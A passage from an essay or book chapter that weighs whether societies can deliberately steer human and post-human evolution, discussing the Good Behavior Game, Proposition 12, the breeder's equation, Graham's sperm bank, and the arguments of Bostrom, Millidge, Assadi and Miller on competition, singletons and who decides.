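These results are impressive for a classroom game, but not typical. *Using a Multicomponent Implementation Strategy to Increase Adoption and Effectiveness* reports effects of 0.10 to 0.49 standard deviations, so an average child who had played would do better than 54% to 69% of children who hadn't. It also reports that schools find it hard to keep the game going. A trial in 77 English primary schools, published in 2018, found no overall improvement in behaviour or reading. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) describe a "spate" of such failures when independent teams deliver prevention programmes that did well in earlier trials. Dennis Embry, one of Wilson's co-authors, works for an institute that distributes a commercial version of the game. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, but it is a good reason to want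 independent trials.

Even where the game works, it is weak evidence that knowing what is valuable changes behaviour. The children get a reward for politeness, so they don't need to understand why it matters. Their teachers may have thought hard about which behaviour to encourage, but then the teachers, not the children, made the conscious selection.

The same method would work for other rules, and how good it is to follow them depends on what they require. A teacher who used the Nazi arithmetic textbook could have run the game just as well. A science of intentional change would make people better at reaching whatever goals they already had, including bad ones.

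In their reply to critics, *Collaborating on evolving the future* (2014), Wilson and his co-authors said that nearly all the commentators applauded their aim. But they sorted the objections into seven groups, two of which were ethical considerations and "Who decides?" Others concerned what counts as evolutionary and how complex societies are. Peschl and Fundneider complained that the original article contained almost nothing about innovation and knowledge creation as sources of change. Their complaint is fair, because rewards can make an existing practice more common, but someone has to think of a new practice before it can be rewarded.

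Wilson later helped start a movement called ProSocial, which tries to answer the question of who decides. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* describes his hope that coalitions of scientists, clinicians and consultants will guide cultural change through a process that includes the people affected. Including them is better than leaving the decision to the scientists, but a group can still agree on a goal that is bad for everyone outside it.

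### Choosing the rules instead of the lunch

Knowing what is valuable may do more good when people choose rules than when they choose what to eat. *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* argues that education alone will not make societies sustainable, and that people should also change prices, institutions and the way choices are presented. Those changes still depend on people wanting them. In 2018, nearly 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Most of the people who voted for it ate meat, and many had presumably been buying the cheapest eggs.

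Voting for the law was easier than buying only food that met its standards. A shopper has to turn down cheaper eggs every week, usually without knowing whether anyone else is doing the same, while a voter decides once and knows that the result will bind everybody. The law also covers food from other states, so farmers who keep their animals in smaller cages can't undercut Californian farmers in California.

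## Whether a population can be held to a chosen course

Proposition 12 took effect within a few years, but a society that chose a direction for its descendants would have to keep to it for many generations. Genetic change is the easiest kind to calculate, because plant and animal breeders have a simple equation for how much selection changes a population.

### The breeder's equation

The equation is R = h²S. The selection differential, S, is how far the parents' average for a trait lies above their whole generation's average, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic effects that add together. The response, R, is how far the next generation's average moves. If heritability is 0.5, children inherit on average half of their parents' distance from the mean.

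Suppose a voluntary programme accounts for 1% of births, the parents in it average one standard deviation above the mean for a trait, and all other parents are average. Then S is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01 standard deviations, and with a heritability of 0.5 the population mean rises by 0.005 standard deviations a generation. If the trait is IQ, that is 0.075 points. Raising the average by 15 points would take 200 generations, or between five and six thousand years.

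Other influences would easily outweigh a gain of that size. Hugh-Jones and Edwards guessed at a genetic decline of about 0.6 IQ points a generation, which is eight times as large.

Breeders change a population much faster because they control nearly all the matings. If a farmer lets only the best 5% of a flock reproduce, S is about 2 standard deviations, and the flock moves as far in one generation as the voluntary programme would move people in 200 generations. Governments that only stop some people from having children have much less effect. Even if a state could identify the 1% of people with the lowest IQs and prevent them from having children, the next generation's average IQ would rise by only about 0.2 points. Sweden, which had one of the most active programmes, sterilised fewer than 1% of its people.

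### A sperm bank in Escondido

Robert Graham, who made his fortune from shatterproof spectacle lenses, first named his Californian sperm bank the Hermann J. Muller Repository for Germinal Choice. Three Nobel laureates agreed to donate, but two withdrew after newspapers reported on the project. The third, the physicist William Shockley, donated once. Graham's assistant then toured university campuses looking for future laureates, and estimated that 6 to 10 percent of the men he asked agreed.

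Graham accepted almost any healthy married woman, without testing her intelligence. This affects S, which depends on both parents. Suppose the donors were three standard deviations above the mean and the mothers were average, so that the couples averaged 1.5. The bank's 217 children made up about three in every million American births between 1982, when the first was born, and 1999. With a heritability of 0.5, they would have raised the average IQ of their generation by roughly 0.00003 points.

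Graham had hoped to follow the children as they grew up, but few families answered his survey. He died in 1997 and his successor died the following year. The two men's relatives closed the bank in 1999, less than one generation after it opened, and destroyed the sperm.

New technology could make the response much larger. If every couple selected embryos and this raised their children's IQ by 2.5 points, the average would rise 33 times as fast as in the voluntary programme. But parents would have to keep wanting the same thing, and people who wanted something else might do better and have more descendants.

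### Minds that hire out their thinking

Bostrom thinks this last problem could defeat any attempt to preserve what we value. In his society of unconscious machines, uploads that hire modules outcompete those that do their own thinking. Engineers could take the modules from many minds. Modules that fit a common standard would earn more because they would work with more partners.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that the most efficient arrangement would still be something like a human mind. He accepts that it could be, because a mathematics module might work well only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular decision-maker. But the human mind may be a good design only for something made of neurons inside a skull.

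In his other scenario, where only drab work pays, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Bostrom argues that this seems remote in rich countries, where most people have leisure, because the economy has long been growing faster than the population. That depends on human reproduction being slow and on most people wanting fewer children than they could have. (Hutterite women, whose religion opposes birth control, had about nine each.) Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers would then grow until most of them earned barely enough to keep running. Economists call this a Malthusian condition.

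Settling other planets would not solve the problem for long. A civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light fills only eight times as much space after twenty years as after ten, while a population that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold over the same decade.

### Would competition really remove what we value?

Poor people also dance and tell jokes, and our ancestors did so under harsh conditions. One explanation is that such displays advertise qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does, so selection might go on rewarding them. Bostrom doubts that it would. Uploads that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, just as a bank checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging their wealth by their watch. Some displays aren't worth preserving anyway, and he gives as examples gang violence and the feasts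 at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) makes a more general objection. He argues that human values themselves came from Malthusian competition, so the model in which such competition destroys everything we care about must contain a mistake. He also discusses "slack", meaning enough spare resources to depart from the most efficient behaviour.

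This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that competition always destroys what is valuable. It is weaker against Bostrom, who claims only that the conditions that made our values useful may not last. Our ancestors needed friends partly because they could not verify whether a stranger intended to keep his word. Uploads that could verify each other's intentions might cooperate very well without affection.

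### What a 1% advantage does

A small advantage can turn a rare type into the large majority if it lasts. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a type that leaves 1% more descendants per generation than everyone else. The ratio of this type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. To reach 1 to 1 it must grow 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01, or about 460 generations. Growing another 99-fold, to 99 to 1, takes about 460 more.

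| Generations | Share of the population with the 1% advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 6.9% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 700 | 91% |
| 920 | 99% |

For human beings, 460 generations is about 13,000 years, so there is no urgency. For uploads that copied themselves once a week, it would be about nine years. In the table, the type still makes up less than 3% of the population after 100 generations, so people who had been warned about it might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the warning was wrong.

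Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agents" for beings that remain conscious and do some things purely because they enjoy them. He distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, or survive in the same numbers while others took over the rest of the universe. He thinks the second would also be a disaster, because eudaemonic agents could have used those resources to live many more good lives.

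### Why prevention would fail

One response is to stop the more competitive types from appearing. Advanced beings could probably eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original. But Bostrom points out that new types also appear in other ways. People change as they learn and grow up, and someone can become a workaholic without any change in her genes. Combining modules from different minds could have unforeseen effects. To prevent all this, a society would have to ban experiments, enhancement and even social reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable.

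Some people alive today would also happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. A policy of prevention would have to get rid of these people first, and he sees no decent way to do it.

By the same arithmetic, even near-perfect prevention would gain little. If a society reduced the competitive type from 1% of the population to one in a million, that type would still reach half the population in about 1,390 generations, only three times as long as it would take from 1%. Bostrom does think laws against specific dangers can help, such as a ban on building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

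### Taxing what wins

The alternative is to change which types do well. Like Dewey, Bostrom thinks laws and customs already help determine who is fit, so he says it would be misleading to describe such a change as helping the weak.

A government could ban outsourcing of mental work, but then it would lose everything the modules produce. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people still outsource the tasks where it helps most. In the example above, a tax that cancelled the 1% advantage would hold the competitive type at 1% of the population, and a higher tax would make it rarer. He doesn't want to eliminate every mind without feelings or hobbies, because robots that feel nothing could make eudaemonic beings richer, just as cows and yeast are useful to us. Such robots are a threat only if they take over the places where eudaemonic beings could live.

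Bostrom gives two reasons why a tax might be needed even if people who value friendship and play can spend their own money on them. The more productive beings might steal that money, or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. And even if everyone respected property, the fastest settlers would claim the parts of space that nobody owned yet.

Values may also drift. If 1% of the eudaemonic agents still interested in play lost that interest each generation and nobody regained it, half would have lost it after 69 generations, even without competition. The survival of such beings is also what economists call a public good. A million people may all want music to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

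### The rival without the tax

Californian farmers who sell in a state without a law like Proposition 12 still have to compete with eggs from hens kept in smaller cages. A country that taxed its most competitive citizens would similarly have to compete with countries that didn't, and it might lose its independence as well as customers.

Two hypothetical countries start at equal size, each with the competitive type at 1% of its population. The first cancels the type's advantage with a tax and uses the money to subsidize activities that do not help the country grow, such as concerts. The second has no tax. After 100 generations the second country is only about 2% larger than the first, but after 460 it is about twice as large, and after 920 about 95 times as large. The tax stops the competitive type from gaining share inside the first country, but selection now acts between the countries. Bostrom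 adds that the taxing country might foresee this and abolish the subsidy long before anyone attacked it.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, with power over the whole world, could control evolution for long, because it would have no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. It could even be a moral code, if enough people held it and it included ways to enforce itself. A singleton might interfere very little with daily life. To keep distant colonies loyal, he suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on.

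Bostrom also considers letting the rivals fight it out. Unlike plants competing for light, they could make alliances, and more advanced beings might be able to bind themselves to an ally permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side in return for permanent protection. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

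His argument is strong if a larger power can always swallow a smaller one. That isn't always true. Luxembourg has survived since the nineteenth century next to France and Germany, each of which now has at least a hundred times as many people. (Germany did occupy it in both world wars, and since then it has relied on allies.)

### Three ways out

Assadi allows for both of Luxembourg's means of survival. He thinks people could avoid an evolutionary future if there were a world government, if separate powers coordinated strongly, or if defence had a strong advantage over attack. Most foragers had none of these when farming spread.

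The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean had a defensive advantage because early farmers could not cross the sea to reach them. Some of them still live by hunting and gathering. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can ever attack another. Assadi describes a strategy in which people compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and only then start living as they want to. This requires a lot of patience, and after a thousand years of constant work their descendants may have forgotten how they had wanted to live.

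One of his examples of coordination is a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s its members limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. Each boat drew a starting place by lot and moved one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have coordinated on a larger scale to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

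The fishers all wanted there to be fish the following year. Coordination is easiest in cases like this, or in an arms race where both sides would rather save the money. It is much harder when one side wants the competition itself. Assadi describes space settlers whose main goal is to multiply and claim more territory. Other settlers could offer them a treaty, but it is hard to see what they could give in return for a promise to stop expanding.

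Even willing partners need to check on each other. Assadi suggests that technology might help, such as reliable lie detectors or robots that two enemies build together to enforce a treaty. As a reason for doubt, he cites a 2015 programming contest that asked people to write nuclear warhead-inspection software that looked innocent but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A country could have used the trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

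### A probability for an unchosen future

Assadi turns his three ways out into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. If each probability is 0.5, for illustration, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight. That assumes humanity doesn't die out first. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of extinction would multiply by 0.8 and get 0.1.

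To bring the one-in-eight chance below 1%, you would have to be about 78% sure that each way out would work even if the earlier ones had failed. This condition matters because the failures are probably correlated. A world too divided to form a government may also be too divided to keep a treaty.

The formula gives a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition, or might collapse. Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time during which Earth can support life. But the bound also relies on the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three ways out. If Millidge is right, competition might sometimes lead to a future that many people would have chosen. If it did so 40% of the time, the bound would fall from one in eight (0.125) to 0.075.

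None of these figures is the chance of a bad future, since an evolutionary future could turn out well.

### The danger of a single power

A world government could do the most damage of the three ways out. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a worldwide totalitarian state would be the worst outcome for human freedom. People under a world government would have no other society to compare it with, whereas East Germans could see life in the West on West German television. Its leaders would not have to worry about falling behind richer countries, and could forbid all change, which Caplan thinks is easier than working out which changes threaten their power. Robin Hanson worries that a government without competitors would slowly decay, as old companies and legal systems often do.

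The power to direct evolution would make all this worse. A government that subsidised eudaemonic minds would have to decide which minds qualified, and its officials might favour their own supporters. If half the population opposed the government, and its policies gave the other half a 1% advantage in each generation, the opponents would shrink to 1% of the population in 460 generations, or nine years if people copied themselves weekly.

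Whether a world government is worth the danger of permanent tyranny depends partly on how likely each disaster is. Suppose the chance of an evolutionary future is 12.5%, a world government would remove it entirely, and permanent tyranny would be just as bad. Then the government is worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below 12.5%. If tyranny would be twice as bad, that chance must be below 6.25%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but twentieth-century history gives little reason to be confident that the chance of tyranny would be so low.

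Bostrom cautions that even if a singleton is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which policies to support now is a separate question, since an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi thinks encouraging coordination may be more promising than world government. He also suspects that any effort may achieve little, because if competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, leaders who decide to stop competition will probably fail.

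Hanson is suspicious of the wish to restrain competition. In his blog post *the past and future of good and evil*, he traces it to foragers, who used shared norms to stop small groups from competing for power within the band. He thinks people have drifted back to this attitude as they have become richer and safer, and that futurists who worry about runaway competition are repeating it. He may be right about where the attitude came from, but people today still have some reason to worry, because the foragers' way of life disappeared almost everywhere once they had to compete with farmers.

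### Is controlling evolution a coherent idea?

The philosopher Lantz Miller (2015), in *Anticipating the ultimate innovation, volitional evolution*, doubts that "controlling our own evolution" means anything definite. He first questions the word "our", having already found difficulties with every reading of "we" he considered (Miller, 2014).

If everyone is to control human evolution together, more than seven billion people would have to agree on a plan and carry it out. If a few leaders are to control it, they would have to impose their plan on everyone else. A small group could alter its own children and live apart from other people, but the parents would then be controlling their children's evolution, not their own. To keep the project going, they would also have to design children who wanted to continue it, and those children would have less choice than their parents had. If people buy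 whatever genetic products they like, nobody controls the population's evolution.

Miller's second objection is to the word "evolution". Biologists sometimes use it for any change in how common different genes are in a population. Miller says people have always caused such changes, for example when two musical people marry, so in this sense there is nothing new to promote. If the word means the origin of new species, directing evolution would require keeping a population separate for many generations while selection acted on it. He adds that evolution has no direction, so "directed evolution" is a contradiction in terms. Nor could we escape evolution's influence by directing it, because the standards we would use are themselves products of evolution.

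The best reply is that steering evolution requires much less than Miller supposes. People need only predict roughly how their actions will change which types become more common, and act on that prediction. Dog breeders do this without the dogs' agreement and without creating a new species. People have always affected gene frequencies, which shows that such steering is possible, and the effect would hardly be trivial if the conscious type became rare. People can steer evolution even though it has no goal, just as engineers can divert a river.

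We can also judge evolution by standards that came from it, just as a woman can use the arithmetic her parents taught her to find mistakes in their tax return.

Many people can bring about a result on purpose without sharing a single will. For example, it is natural to say that humanity eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, even though health workers and governments did the work and most of the four billion people then alive had no part in the decision. Miller is right, though, that the word "we" can hide who decides and who has to obey. He complains that Bostrom proposes worldwide control of evolution without discussing how people would agree on its aims or what would happen to those who refused. This criticism is fair, but it concerns the plan's legitimacy, and a plan can be coherent without being legitimate.

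Miller also asks how anyone could know what people will need in a society that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious problem for anything as slow as the 1% programme, whose founders would have to guess which traits will be useful more than five thousand years ahead. Conditions can change a great deal in that time, as they probably did for carriers of the *TYK2* variant. Taxes are easier to correct than genes, because a government that discovered it had been taxing the wrong kind of mind could change the rate the following year, if enough people with that kind of mind remained to object.
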